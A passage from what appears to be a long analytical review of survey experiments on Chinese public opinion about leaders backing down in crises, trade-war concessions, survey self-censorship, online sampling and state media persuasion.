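| The attacker threatened to make intervention very costly (counterthreat) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
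| The attacker promised to cooperate on regional stability after the war (reassurance) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The attacker said outsiders should not be involved in a conflict between two countries (normative framing) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| The UN Secretary General called it inappropriate for the US to intervene unilaterally | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Military experts said that intervention would be very costly | 1.7 | 1.4 |

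Suppose 30% approve when the story has no extra sentence, which means odds of 30 to 70. Multiplying those odds by 1.6 raises approval to about 41%, and doubling them raises it to about 46%. All five sentences raised approval by more than chance would usually produce, but the differences between them are too small to show which works best.

The attacker's appeal to non-interference had the largest estimated effect on approval and the smallest on reputation, and the effect on reputation could be due to chance. Perhaps the appeal persuaded people that the war was none of their business without making the retreat look any stronger. The attacker's words also seemed to work about as well as those of the United Nations, even though people had little reason to trust an invader.

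Quek and Johnston's Chinese experiment left open whether people object to the threat itself. Comparing the threat with the experts' warning in the American experiment helps answer this, because both described intervention as very costly and differed mainly in whether the enemy or the experts said so. The source made almost no difference. Americans evidently did not mind much that their president had given in to a threat, as long as the danger was a good reason for caution.

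So being threatened does not always make a retreat more humiliating. But the attacker in the American scenario was an unnamed country fighting someone else, and the United States could leave without losing anything of its own. A Chinese leader who backs down over the Diaoyu Islands concedes territory that China claims, to a country whose power many Chinese people resent. The counterthreat is therefore the riskiest of Quek's three strategies for a foreign government dealing with Beijing.

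Normative framing may have better prospects, because Chinese officials profess a policy of non-intervention. If a rival cites that policy, Beijing can back down for a reason its citizens already know. This could work when China has threatened to enter someone else's conflict, but it is unlikely to work when China has a claim of its own.

Reassurance works only if people believe it. In another experiment, summarised on his University of Hong Kong page, Quek found that leaders who enter a conflict after promising not to fight lose approval at home, partly for the inconsistency. He argues that a public promise of peace can therefore be credible in the same way as a public threat. The American replication from 2021 makes this less certain, because it found no lower support for leaders who broke such promises. A rival that wants to reassure people can avoid relying on a promise by making a concession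 first.

### Returning less, the same or more

Quek and Yeung's book is about what happens when one side in a trade war does this and the other has to respond. They distinguish three kinds of response:

- **balanced reciprocity** is returning as much as the other side gave;
- **semi-reciprocity** is returning less;
- **super-reciprocity** is returning more.

Governments rarely exchange identical things, so the size people perceive each concession to be is what matters. Unequal exchanges are common in real trade talks. In the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, India agreed to cut its tariffs by about 6% in return for cuts of just over 1% in the tariffs on its exports.

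Quek and Yeung surveyed 1,913 people in the United States and 1,601 in China in April and May 2023. They designed each sample to resemble the country's population in sex, age, ethnicity and geography. Respondents imagined that it was 2025 and that the two countries were in a trade war that was costly to both. A real trade war was under way at the time of the survey, but Quek and Yeung chose a date after the end of Joe Biden's term so that current politics would influence respondents less.

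In the story, one government called on the other to work together toward ending the trade war, and removed its tariffs on $100 billion of the other country's goods. The other government then removed its tariffs on $50 billion, $100 billion or $150 billion of goods, or announced it would keep them all. Some respondents read that the United States went first, and others that China did. Quek and Yeung tested all eight versions in both countries to see how each public would react to each exchange.

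Respondents said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation. Quek and Yeung avoided asking about the leader or the government, a more sensitive question in China. The table gives the share who approved.

| Tariffs the second country removed | US first: Chinese approval | US first: American approval | China first: Chinese approval | China first: American approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
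| none | 70% | 60% | 63% | 45% |
| on $50 billion of goods | 84% | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| on $100 billion of goods | 77% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| on $150 billion of goods | 79% | 77% | 76% | 67% |

Each Chinese figure is based on about 200 respondents and each American figure on about 240, so chance could shift the gap between two figures from the same country by 8 or 9 points.

In the scenario where the United States removes its tariffs on $100 billion of Chinese goods, 70% of Chinese respondents approve if China refuses to remove any of its own, and 77% approve if it matches the American cut. The government thus gains 7 points of approval by conceding, though that gap alone could be due to chance. But approval across the three kinds of cut averages 80%, 10 points above refusal, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

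If China returns only half of what the United States concedes, Chinese approval rises from 77% to 84%, which may again be chance, but American approval of the opening concession falls from 79% to 63%, a drop too large to be chance. Beijing would gain at most a few points at home, and the American government would find it harder to offer further concessions. Quek and Yeung conclude that both governments do best when the United States moves first and China returns as much or more, because between 77% and 79% of the public in each country then approves.

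In Yue's August 2018 survey, by contrast, holding firm was much more popular than conceding. The two surveys asked different people different questions in different years, so the gap between them is not an experimental result. But the obvious explanation is the difference in US behavior. In Yue's scenario, the United States made demands and threatened tariffs. In Quek and Yeung's, it offered something and asked for cooperation, so a Chinese concession looked like a fair response.

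However, 70% of Chinese respondents still approved when their government accepted the American cut and gave nothing in return. Just 45% of Americans approved when their own government did the same to China, the only case in either country without majority approval. In these results, public opinion allows Beijing to reciprocate but puts little pressure on it to do so.

Chinese respondents did not object when their government conceded more than it had received. This is the most surprising result, because people often want their country to gain more than a rival and tend to dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are on the losing side. Approval was 79% when China removed tariffs on $150 billion of goods and 77% when it removed them on $100 billion. The margin of error allows for a loss of about 6 points, so a small backlash is possible but a large one is not.

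### Who moves first

When China and the United States make equal tariff cuts, the order makes almost no difference to Chinese approval, which is 77% if the United States goes first and 76% if China does. The order matters a lot when China removes tariffs on $50 billion more in goods than the United States does. In that case, 79% of Chinese respondents approve if the United States goes first and China chooses to return more, but 67% approve if China goes first and the United States returns only half as much.

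The first exchange also frees more trade from tariffs than the second ($250 billion versus $150 billion), and some respondents may prefer lower tariffs. But if respondents cared only about which country gave more, they should have disliked both exchanges equally. They seem to care whether China chose to be generous or the Americans took advantage of it.

A partial response did little to raise approval in the country that moved first. Chinese approval was 67% when the United States returned half and 63% when it returned nothing, and the corresponding American figures were 63% and 60%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Quek and Yeung suggest that people judge a response by whether it at least matches the opening offer. A token concession from the United States would therefore do little to help Beijing defend an opening concession.

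The experiment included no amount between $50 billion and $100 billion, so it is unclear how close to equal a response has to be to count as a match. People might well accept $90 billion. As Quek and Yeung point out, the threshold probably also depends on how the two governments describe the exchange.

The 2025 tariff truce, for example, left American tariffs on Chinese goods at 30% and Chinese tariffs on American goods at 10%. The remaining rates look unequal, but someone who compares the size of the cuts, or notes that both sides stopped at the same time, may see a fair exchange. A Chinese leader can therefore defend such an agreement as mutual, which may be safer than calling it a victory because Washington can describe it the same way without contradicting Beijing.

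Going first is a gamble for either leader. If *p* is the probability that the United States will match a Chinese cut, and it otherwise does nothing, then

**expected Chinese approval = 76*p* + 63(1 − *p*) = 63 + 13*p***

Whether going first is worth trying depends on how many people would approve of leaving the tariffs alone. Quek and Yeung did not include a version in which neither side made a concession, so that share is unknown. If it were a hypothetical 70%, going first would raise approval only if *p* was above 7/13, or about 54%. Beijing would need to be fairly confident of an American response, and it could get that assurance in private talks before announcing anything.

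The American government takes a similar risk when it goes first, since approval there falls from 79% to 60% if China does nothing. A simultaneous announcement, like the one in May 2025, avoids this risk for both leaders and makes it harder for critics in either country to say that their side gave in first.

### Why people undervalue what the other side gives

Quek and Yeung suggest why the same $50 billion could look adequate or inadequate. Quek's earlier work on costly signals found that senders take their own signals more seriously than receivers do, and something similar may happen with concessions. Chinese people may see their country doing something good when it returns half, but when the United States returns half, the $100 billion that China gave may be more vivid to them than the $50 billion it got back.

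In an experiment on war apologies, Quek and colleagues varied the form of a Japanese apology and the Chinese government's official reaction, and surveyed people in both countries. Direct apologies had a positive effect. But Japanese respondents thought an apology was more sincere than Chinese respondents did, and they underestimated how willing the Chinese were to conciliate. A government may therefore be too pessimistic about the response when considering a concession, yet expect more gratitude than it will get after making one.

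The Chinese government's reaction affected support for conciliation in China and for apologising in Japan. Beijing can therefore help a foreign leader who makes it an offer by receiving the offer well, or ruin the offer by belittling it. Koo and Quek found the reverse problem, in which American statements made things harder for Beijing.

### Nationalists and party members

Quek and Yeung found that nationalists in both countries generally approved of what their country did, whether or not it reciprocated, which suggests that they are not the main obstacle to a deal. The study counted people as nationalists if they gave a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale when asked how much they believed their country was superior to others. The preference for reciprocating came mainly from everyone else, who approved much less when their country refused. Communist Party members also approved strongly either way.

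The most nationalistic citizens did not punish concessions, which is convenient for a Chinese leader. They may trust their government to know best. But this does not show that nationalists in general are easy to satisfy. Yue's hawks, who were much keener on holding firm, had hostile views of Americans, and a person can think China superior without thinking that Americans break their word. The scenario also didn't involve giving way to a threat, which nationalists disliked most in the Diaoyu experiment.

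Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain why people wanted their country to reciprocate, since people who are comfortable taking risks cared as much as others about leaving a concession unanswered. Political knowledge also made little difference. That result is useful because the scenario told everyone that the trade war was costly to both countries, which less knowledgeable people might not otherwise have assumed.

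The written comments add little. When China returned half of what it had received, only 14 Chinese respondents disapproved. A few explained why, including one who wrote that China should remove tariffs on $100 billion of goods "or even more". When China went first and the United States returned more, 16 disapproved. Two of them objected to China having gone first, and one of those two wanted to see how sincere the Americans were before China did anything. Of the 50 Americans who disapproved of returning half and gave usable reasons, 32 complained that the exchange was unequal or unfair.

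The results probably apply better to tariff negotiations than to other disputes. Anyone can compare $50 billion with $100 billion, but real tariff agreements are harder to compare because they involve different rates on thousands of products. It is harder still to say what concession would match withdrawing a ship or accepting an inspection. When the comparison is less obvious, people will depend more on their own government and the rival government to tell them whether the exchange was fair.

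### Reputation at home and abroad

An equal exchange gives foreigners little reason to think either country is weak, but a retreat with nothing in return gives them a reason to think the retreating country is. In the Japanese "mirror experiment" reported in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, the explanations that satisfied people at home generally did not repair the country's reputation abroad.

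*Untying Hands* is consistent with this. Its American respondents thought their country's reputation had suffered less when the attacker had threatened or reassured them, but they were judging their own country, and the study did not measure the attacker's view.

A good reason for backing down can persuade citizens that their leader acted sensibly, but a foreign rival trying to predict what the country will do next time may take the same reason as confirmation that it will back down again. If a Chinese leader says that a war would hurt the country's development, that will probably be just as true in the next crisis. A reason that applies only once, such as a natural disaster at home, should do less harm abroad, though Kohama, Quek and Tago did not test this.

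The Japanese approval figures are only a rough guide to China. The result about outsiders is more likely to apply there, because it depends on what foreigners conclude from a retreat, and they have little reason to judge Beijing more generously than Tokyo. They may even judge it less generously if they assume that Chinese official explanations are propaganda.

However, the officials who decide how to treat China in the next crisis may judge a retreat differently from survey respondents. Diplomats and intelligence analysts know more about why a government backed down, and they may give more weight to its military strength than to a single retreat. If they do draw the same conclusion as ordinary foreigners, a Chinese leader who expects to face the same rival again should prefer exchanging concessions to making a well-explained retreat, even if the two would be equally popular at home.

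## Whether the survey answers can be trusted and whom they represent

In each of these experiments, some respondents may have withheld criticism of their country's conduct because they lived under a one-party state and were answering strangers. Most were probably better educated and more urban than the country as a whole, and many were judging a hypothetical crisis. The main experiments on military disputes also took place about ten years ago, between 2014 and 2016.

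### Do respondents hide their criticism?

Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, reports never having heard of anyone in China getting into trouble for a survey answer. But respondents cannot tell who will see their answers, and some prefer not to answer. Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen estimate from the rate of "don't know" and missing answers that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing what they think of the regime. Women, older people, villagers, the less educated and people outside the Communist Party are more likely to leave sensitive questions unanswered. People born in the late 1980s and early 1990s leave them unanswered about as rarely as people in Western democracies.

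Researchers use a list experiment to detect false answers, which counting missing answers does not catch. One group reads a few harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. Another group does the same with a sensitive statement added, such as one supporting Xi Jinping. Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with, so they have less reason to lie.

**share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count with it − average count without it**

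If the averages are 2.1 and 1.4, then 70% agree with the sensitive statement.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used a list experiment to measure support for Xi. According to Truex, about 95% of their respondents said they supported him when asked directly, but the list experiment's estimate was only 65–70%. In a similar study, Robinson and Tannenberg found that 24.5–26.5% of respondents censored themselves. Other studies with indirect questions have found a much smaller gap or none. Truex concludes that surveys almost certainly exaggerate support for the party, but that nobody has measured by how much in a good national sample.

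Careless answers may account for part of the gap. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, and the difference of 0.5 looks like 50% support whatever they think. If a fifth of respondents did this and 95% of the others supported Xi, the list experiment would put his support at 86%. More than half would have to answer at random to bring the figure down to 70%, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

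Support for Xi is one of the most sensitive subjects a Chinese survey can raise, and foreign policy seems easier to criticise. Carter, Carter and Schick estimate that 30–35% of people do not support Xi, but that only about one in six or seven of them admits it. In Li and Chen's invasion experiment, about 45% of respondents openly disapproved of dropping a verbal threat. Concealment on the same scale is impossible there, because if only one in six critics had admitted their disapproval, there would be more critics than respondents.

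Milder concealment could still distort estimates of how much public support leaders lose by backing down, and the size of the distortion depends on who hides their views. Suppose, for example, that 40% of people really disapprove when China stays out of a conflict and 60% when it makes a threat and retreats.

| Who hides their disapproval | Disapprove: stayed out | Disapprove: retreated | Measured cost |
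|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| a tenth of all respondents, who would disapprove either way | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| a quarter of the critics in each group | 30% | 45% | 15 |
| a tenth of the critics when China stayed out, a quarter when it retreated | 36% | 45% | 9 |

Respondents who hide their disapproval do not change the measured gap in disapproval between backing down and staying out if they would have disapproved of both. The gap shrinks if some of them disapprove only of backing down, and it shrinks most if criticising a retreat is riskier than criticising a decision to stay out. Suppose a quarter of Li and Chen's respondents hid any disapproval, whichever version they read, but privately reacted like everyone else. The true gap for a dropped verbal threat would then be 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 points, the same as in Tomz's American survey, so hidden disapproval in China could explain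 the entire apparent difference between the two countries.

Fear of criticising the government is therefore a poor reason to doubt that Li and Chen found a real loss of public support. It is a somewhat better reason to doubt Yue's finding that breaking a pledge did not itself reduce support, but only if people were more afraid to criticise a broken pledge than a plain concession. Yue's respondents were willing to rate the government lower for conceding, so they were not hiding all their disapproval.

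Respondents who are not afraid may still treat the survey as an exam. Yasheng Huang, a scholar whom Truex quotes, warns that Chinese respondents sometimes try to guess the "standard" answer. When the question is about Beijing giving in to the United States, they might think a loyal citizen should approve of whatever the government did, which would lead the survey to underestimate how much public support leaders lose by yielding. They might also think a patriot should want China to stand firm, and the survey would then overestimate that loss.

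Respondents may give the answer they think the government would like. This is a bigger problem for experiments on justifications, because phrases about China's peaceful identity or its development come from official language and hint at that answer. A wish to please the government may account for some of the approval that leaders regained with the justifications Quek and Johnston tested. It cannot explain the fall in approval after American military threats, although a wish to sound patriotic could.

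Pollsters, too, avoid sensitive subjects. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) notes that the China Pulse survey avoids questions about domestic policy. According to Brookings' *Chinese citizens’ affection for Taiwanese may reduce risk of cross-Strait conflict*, the Chicago Council and the Carter Center left questions about using force against Taiwan out of their 2025 telephone poll because the subject was too sensitive. This probably makes the remaining questions safer to answer. But a survey that avoids domestic policy cannot show whether people angered by a retreat abroad also think worse of the government's record at home.

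### Who takes online surveys

Over the past ten years, large face-to-face surveys in China have become harder to arrange, and researchers have turned to online panels of volunteers, most of whom take surveys for payment. According to Truex, some panel members are in effect professional survey takers who rush through the questions, and others are bots.

Guo and Kostka's *Appendices for Knowing is Disturbing* gives an unusually full account of one such survey, about digital surveillance. The market research company Qualtrics recruited the respondents, mainly app users and gamers who earned rewards such as virtual currency. Of the 5,747 people who finished the questionnaire, Guo and Kostka removed 1,231 for taking less than six minutes. They set quotas for age, gender and region, and their final sample of 4,507 was similar to the national population in age and gender but not in other traits.

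| | Survey | Country |
|---|---|---|
| University education | 62% | 18% |
| Rural | 8% | 36% |
| Communist Party members | 25% | 7% |

Quek and Yeung's Chinese sample had no quota for education, so it may also have too many graduates. Random assignment still makes the comparison between versions fair, but the result describes the whole country only if villagers and people with little schooling react to a retreat in the same way as the people sampled.

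Researchers can correct for known imbalances by giving some answers more weight:

**weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample**

Rural residents make up 36% of the population but 8% of the respondents in Guo and Kostka's survey, so weighting the sample to match the population would count each rural respondent 4.5 times. In an experiment with 200 people per group and the same rural share, 16 people in each group would represent 36% of the population. If two of those 16 changed their minds, the group's weighted result would move by 4.5 points.

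Weighting can achieve little when a group is small in the sample, as Li and Chen's invasion experiment shows. Audience costs were 10 points among graduates and 3.8 points among everyone else. In a country where 18% have a university education, the weighted average is 0.18 × 10 + 0.82 × 3.8 = 4.9 points. The estimate for non-graduates is so imprecise that this average could be off by 11 or 12 points. The true national figure might be zero, or it might be higher than the figure for graduates.

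Weights cannot represent people who are missing from the sample, and Truex has never seen a survey that adequately covers Tibetans or Uyghurs. Weights also cannot correct false answers, or account for the ways in which villagers who answer surveys in return for game credits differ from their neighbours.

It is unclear which way the surplus of graduates in online panels biases the results. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) report in *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* that 46% of people who left school after junior high would rule out force against Taiwan under any circumstances, compared with 34% of those with at least a junior college education. An online panel may therefore overstate public support for a hard line on Taiwan. But Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) also find, in *Threat and Opportunity*, that better-educated people feel warmer towards the United States, so a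 panel might understate public anger at conceding to Washington.

Telephone polls avoid relying on volunteer panels but have other problems. The 2025 poll that Kafura and colleagues describe sampled 91,806 mobile numbers and yielded 1,002 interviews, about one for every 92 numbers. Its margin of error equals that of a perfectly random sample of about 570 people. Respondents also have to speak to an interviewer, which may feel less private than tapping a screen. This poll and the online surveys do agree on the broad point that most Chinese people have a low opinion of the United States, which is reassuring.

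### Invented crises and real ones

When a vignette uses an invented country, respondents cannot remember what their government really said about the dispute, as Yue's respondents may have done with Beijing's real pledge to resist American tariffs. But they still have to imagine whatever the vignette leaves out. In Li and Chen's invasion story, respondents who read that China threatened to push the invader out may assume that the victim was China's ally, or that China was sure of winning, while those who read that China stayed out have no reason to assume either. If respondents assume the victim was an ally, part of their anger at the dropped threat would be anger at abandoning that ally.

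The vignette described the invader, which left respondents less to guess, but it did not mention an alliance. A later experiment could state that there was no alliance, or ask respondents at the end what they had assumed.

People's answers about Taiwan can depend heavily on the situation they have in mind. In a September 2024 survey reported in *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues 2025), 55% of respondents agreed that China should not use force to resolve the Taiwan problem under any circumstances. Yet when asked how long China should wait before using force, only 18% answered that no military action was needed, while the other 82% picked a period, most often "within 5 years". At least 37% of respondents must therefore have both rejected force under any circumstances and picked a period. They may have been thinking of an unprovoked attack when they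 answered the first question and of a last resort when they answered the second, or the second question may have led them to accept that force would come.

A respondent also reads a vignette once, and nobody contradicts it. In a real crisis, state media might repeat the government's reason for weeks while rumours and foreign reports compete with it, and many people would hear nothing. If a broken threat lowers approval of the government by 12 points among people who know about it, but only half the public knows, overall approval falls by 6 points. Repetition could make the loss larger or smaller, depending on whose account people hear most.

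Real events move Chinese opinion, which is some evidence that the experiments measure more than a reaction to a questionnaire. Approval of the government dipped after the American naval patrols that Dafoe and colleagues studied, and views of the United States improved after the tariff truce of May 2025. A China Pulse survey of 2,500 adults between April and June 2026 happened to span Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing. Lianhe Zaobao's *调查：台若独立多数大陆民众支持有限军事行动* (2026) reports that the share who would rule out force against Taiwan under any circumstances rose from 32% before the summit to 40% after it.

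But support for a full-scale attack if Taiwan formally declared independence also rose, from 21% to 29% overall and from 17% to 34% among people under 40. The summit may have made force seem less necessary in ordinary times and American intervention less likely in an emergency. Different people answered before and after the summit, so some of the change may have other causes. Still, people's general attitude to force is an unreliable basis for predicting how they would judge a particular retreat.

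### How opinion has changed since the main experiments

The surveys by Li and Chen, Weiss and Dafoe, and Quek and Johnston predate the trade war with the United States, the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Opinion on Taiwan has moved quickly even in the past two years. The table shows how many people agreed and disagreed that China should not use force there under any circumstances.

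| Survey | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 55% | 25% |
| July–August 2025 | 51% | 29% |
| October 2025–January 2026 | 38% | 45% |
| April–June 2026 | 37% | 46% |

The survey in the first row used a different panel, which included nobody over 54, and a slightly different question. The second row comes from a pilot for China Pulse. Unlike the second survey, the third mentioned a neutral answer in the question itself, but that cannot easily explain the drop, because the share who neither agreed nor disagreed did not grow. Lianhe Zaobao gives 41% and 43% for the third survey, perhaps because the researchers have since changed how they weight the answers. Even with those figures, opposition to force fell by 10 points within months. The 8-point change around the 2026 summit suggests that the drop may not be a lasting trend.

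It also doesn't mean that people now want a war. Support for a full-scale attack if Taiwan declared independence was 32% in the winter survey and 24% in the spring one. Far more people (81% and then 77%) supported limited operations such as seizing Taiwan's outlying islands. About half in each survey thought force would only make the Taiwan issue worse.

Chinese attitudes to the United States have hardened more clearly. Zeller and colleagues cite polls in which 39% of Chinese respondents viewed the United States favourably in 2020 and 23.5% did in 2024. In their own surveys, the share who saw it as a threat to China's national security rose from 61% in the summer of 2025 to 73% that winter. These polls do not go back to 2015, and the favourability figures come from different organisations, so the total change since the main experiments is uncertain.

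Quek and Johnston's finding that backing down under American military threats lowers approval is the result most likely to have grown stronger. More people now see the United States as a danger, and leaders may find it harder to excuse backing down by pointing to China's weakness. Kafura and colleagues report that in the 2025 telephone poll, 31% thought China had the stronger military and 39% thought the two countries were about equal. Most of the public would therefore see a leader who gave way to American pressure today as yielding to a country no stronger than China.

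The appeal to development has probably lasted better, since people can dislike a rival and still accept that conflict would hurt the economy. In the 2024 survey, 70% agreed that China's continued prosperity required friendly and peaceful relations with the United States, although only 23.5% had a favourable view of it.

It is harder to guess how the audience cost has changed, because a more hawkish public would disapprove more of both staying out and backing down. Age adds to the uncertainty, because Li and Chen found in 2014 that the audience cost was much smaller among people under 30, who are now mostly in their thirties. The national average may have fallen if their schooling explains the difference, since they would have kept their attitudes as they aged, but it need not have changed if the difference was only due to their youth.

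### How the main experiments compare

The ratings below are judgements about how much each doubt could affect an experiment's main result. A small doubt is unlikely to change the result, a moderate one could change its size, and a serious one could make it disappear.

| Experiment and survey date | Fear and expected answers | Sample | Realism | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Chen, invasion (2014) | Small: hiding criticism would usually shrink the cost they found | Serious: too few people without degrees | Serious: respondents may assume an alliance | Moderate |
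| Li and Chen, peacekeeping (2015) | Small: same reason | Moderate | Moderate: invented war, but a familiar kind of decision | Small: no rival involved |
| Weiss and Dafoe, threats and bluster (2015–16) | Moderate: praising tough talk is both loyal and patriotic | Moderate: internet users only | Small: China's own disputes | Serious: people may have tired of bluster |
| Quek and Johnston, justifications (2015) | Moderate: official reasons hint at the expected answer | Moderate | Moderate: real islands, invented crisis | Moderate: views of the United States have worsened |
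| Yue, tariffs (2018–19) | Moderate: holding firm is the patriotic answer | Moderate: internet users only | Small for yielding, serious for the broken pledge, since people may have remembered a real one | Moderate: a second trade war has followed |
| Koo and Quek, win frames (during the trade war) | Serious: a victory claim gives respondents the expected answer | Moderate | Moderate: no competing accounts over weeks of news | Moderate |
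| Quek and Yeung, matched concessions (2023) | Small: questions about the country, not its leader | Moderate: quotas did not cover education | Moderate: real tariff cuts are harder to compare | Small |

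## Whether public disapproval limits what Beijing can do

A Chinese leader who loses 12 points of approval for dropping a threat does not face an election afterwards, and may be able to ignore the loss. Getting from disapproval in a survey to a limit on what Beijing can do takes three further premises:

1. Citizens who disapprove of a retreat do something about it that leaders want to avoid.
2. The government cannot simply talk these citizens round.
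3. Foreign governments see that the Chinese public would punish a retreat, and believe it.

If the first two conditions hold, backing down does the leader some political harm at home. A public threat becomes more credible abroad only if the third also holds. Weeks's conditions are much the same, but they apply to party insiders rather than the general public.

### What displeased citizens say they would do

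In their peacekeeping survey, Li and Chen asked people what they would do if they were dissatisfied with the government's foreign policy. Respondents answered in their own words, and Li and Chen sorted 2,063 of the answers into six groups. The second column covers the 427 people who had disapproved of what the government did in the story.

| Answer | Everyone | Those who disapproved |
|---|---|---|
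| do nothing | 40% | 36% |
| the government is doing fine | 15% | 7% |
| talk to friends | 14% | 17% |
| complain on social media | 17% | 23% |
| complain to the government | 11% | 14% |
| protest | 2% | 4% |

Many respondents who said they would do nothing thought that ordinary people's opinions don't matter. Those who said they would complain to the government mentioned the Foreign Ministry's online message board, complaint hotlines and members of the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

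Leaders can notice only the last three kinds of response, which add up to 31% of all respondents and 41% of those who disapproved. Backing down raised disapproval by 8.7 points in this experiment, or 87 people in every 1,000. If these people behaved like the other disapprovers, about 20 of them would complain on social media, 12 would complain to the government, and 3 or 4 would protest. In a city with a million adults, that would be more than 3,000 protesters. But writing "protest" in a survey is much easier than facing the police, and the respondents were younger and more urban than the country as a whole.

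The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In their February 2014 survey, Li and Chen had given people who disapproved a short list of responses to choose from. Of these people, 52% chose forwarding posts online, 23% chose posting their own comments, and 24% chose doing nothing. So three-quarters said they would act online, compared with 23% of the disapprovers who had to think of an action themselves. The list contained little besides posting online, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

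Li and Chen also looked separately at party members with degrees, the group in their sample that most resembles the elite who choose China's leaders. If dissatisfied, about 36% of this group would do something the government could notice, compared with 27% of people who were neither members nor graduates. Li and Chen write that most of the members with degrees who would act chose official channels, but in their table 16% of the group would complain to the government and 18% would complain on social media. The difference between the groups is real but modest, and it doesn't show how often a retreat would dissatisfy them.

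Complaints matter most to a government if they can turn into protests. Li and Chen argue that online anger can lead to street protest because it shows people that others agree with them and tells them where to gather. They add that an authoritarian leader has more to fear from this than an elected one, who risks losing office but not personal safety. The Chinese government knows this and has worked hard to stop complaints from becoming protests. Li and Chen cite research from 2013 which found that censors tolerated even explicit criticism of leaders, but not posts that could set off collective action.

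So the first premise is partly true. Some citizens would make their displeasure known, and a few might do more. This does not show that leaders would decide differently, and Li and Chen acknowledge that they do not know how leaders see or react to such complaints.

### Television news for a reversed policy

If the government can persuade people that a retreat was right, it will face less public disapproval. In *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing*, Pan, Shao and Xu tested whether state television can persuade people to support a policy after the government has changed its position on it. They studied China's dispute with the Philippines in the South China Sea and the reform of state-owned companies.

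Pan and colleagues worked with Chinese media professionals to make two-minute segments in the style of *Xinwen Lianbo*, the evening news programme that 55–60 million people watch each night. The positions came from real broadcasts. According to the appendix, the hawkish material on the Philippines dated from 2013 and 2016 and the dovish material from July 2017. The hawkish video described China's sovereignty and territory as "sacred and inviolable", while the dovish one covered trade and common prosperity. A third video gave background facts. The same Chinese academic appeared in all three so that differences between speakers could not affect the results.

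Each of the 830 respondents watched one randomly chosen video on each subject, then placed themselves on a scale from 1 (China must defend its sovereignty) to 3 (China should cooperate and set the dispute aside). Compared with the background video, the dovish one raised the average by about 0.15 and the hawkish one lowered it by about 0.3. A rise of 0.15 is equivalent to 15 in every 100 people moving one step towards cooperation.

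The background video was not quite neutral. Its expert recommended "flexible strategies" and looking for common ground, so the dovish video had less to add. This may help explain why the hawkish video seems twice as persuasive. On an index of nine related questions, the two effects were closer in size, at 0.19 and 0.26 standard deviations.

Before showing the videos, Pan and colleagues asked respondents about issues such as using force against Taiwan. The videos influenced people with nationalistic views about as much as everyone else. Many of the effects across the two subjects remained 48 hours later, although only 354 people took the follow-up survey. The videos did not change how much people trusted the regime.

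This is a real problem for the second premise, because two minutes of official news made people more willing to set aside a territorial dispute, and an actual campaign would last for weeks. But participants did not read that China had threatened the Philippines and then backed down, and they did not rate a leader. People could agree that cooperation is sensible and still not forgive a government that had promised the opposite.

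### Propaganda after the end of zero-COVID

Yang and Zhu (2025) came closer to testing this in *Twisted tongue*, which studies the reversal of a domestic policy. For almost three years, the Chinese government had used lockdowns and quarantines to suppress COVID-19, and state media had praised the policy relentlessly. After protests in November 2022, the government dropped nearly all the restrictions in early December, and state media began to play down the danger of the virus.

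Yang and Zhu surveyed 3,314 people that December. Everyone read real excerpts from Xinhua, the state news agency. A control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky. The other four groups read reports in favour of reopening, either "soft" ones that cited medical experts or "hard" ones that used commands and slogans. Two of these groups first read a November report defending the old policy in the same style.

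The reports did change opinions about the policy. On a seven-point scale, support for reopening rose by 0.25 among people who read only the soft report and by 0.17 among those who read only the hard one. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so Yang and Zhu think the change in the official position mattered more than the arguments for it. They also point out that some people may have favoured reopening all along and felt safer admitting it after reading the reports.

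None of the reports improved people's opinion of how the government had handled COVID-19. All four estimates were below zero, though only one clearly was. Ratings fell by 0.16 points among people who had read experts defending the lockdowns and then experts defending their removal. This drop is small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Yang and Zhu had expected it, since a more convincing argument for the new policy makes the old one look more foolish.

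Yang and Zhu also asked whether people would join a protest against a seven-day local lockdown. Contradictory hard reports reduced willingness to protest by 0.23 points, perhaps because a government that can reverse itself so bluntly looks powerful. The hard report in favour of reopening did not reliably reduce willingness on its own, but it raised by 0.24 points people's belief that the state would regard such a protest as justified. People could now cite Beijing's own words against local officials who were slow to change.

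A similar problem could arise in foreign policy. If the government spent months telling citizens that an island is sacred and then ordered the navy to leave, nationalists might quote the earlier slogans at the local officials or commanders who carried out the order. This is only an extrapolation, because Yang and Zhu studied the reverse case, in which the protesters quoted the new policy.

Both experiments suggest that official media can move opinion on a policy without raising trust in the government or approval of its record. They differ on whether the reversal itself hurts the government's standing. Pan and colleagues found no loss of trust, whereas Yang and Zhu found lower ratings in one of the two groups shown contradictory positions. The most likely reason is that Pan and colleagues showed each person only one position on each subject, so nothing in the experiment reminded viewers of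 the other. The subjects also differ, since lockdowns had disrupted nearly everyone's life, while few people have personal experience of a shoal in the South China Sea.

Respondents in the experiments on backing down learn of the threat and the retreat within a few lines, so the experiments resemble Yang and Zhu's contradictory reports more than their single broadcasts. If state media stopped mentioning a threat and censors deleted old posts about it, fewer people would connect the retreat to the threat, and the government would lose less approval than the surveys suggest. Yang and Zhu cite research in which soft propaganda appears mainly on social media, where officials can delete it once it is out of date.

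### Persuading the most patriotic

Nationalists are the citizens most likely to object to a retreat, so it matters whether official persuasion reaches them. In experiments on how the Chinese government contains anti-foreign feeling, Quek and Chan used a "question-as-treatment" design, in which a survey question serves as the treatment.

The greater willingness to cooperate that researchers found may be enough for a leader who wants to sign an agreement, even where feelings did not change. But the dislike remains, and a later incident could make it matter again.

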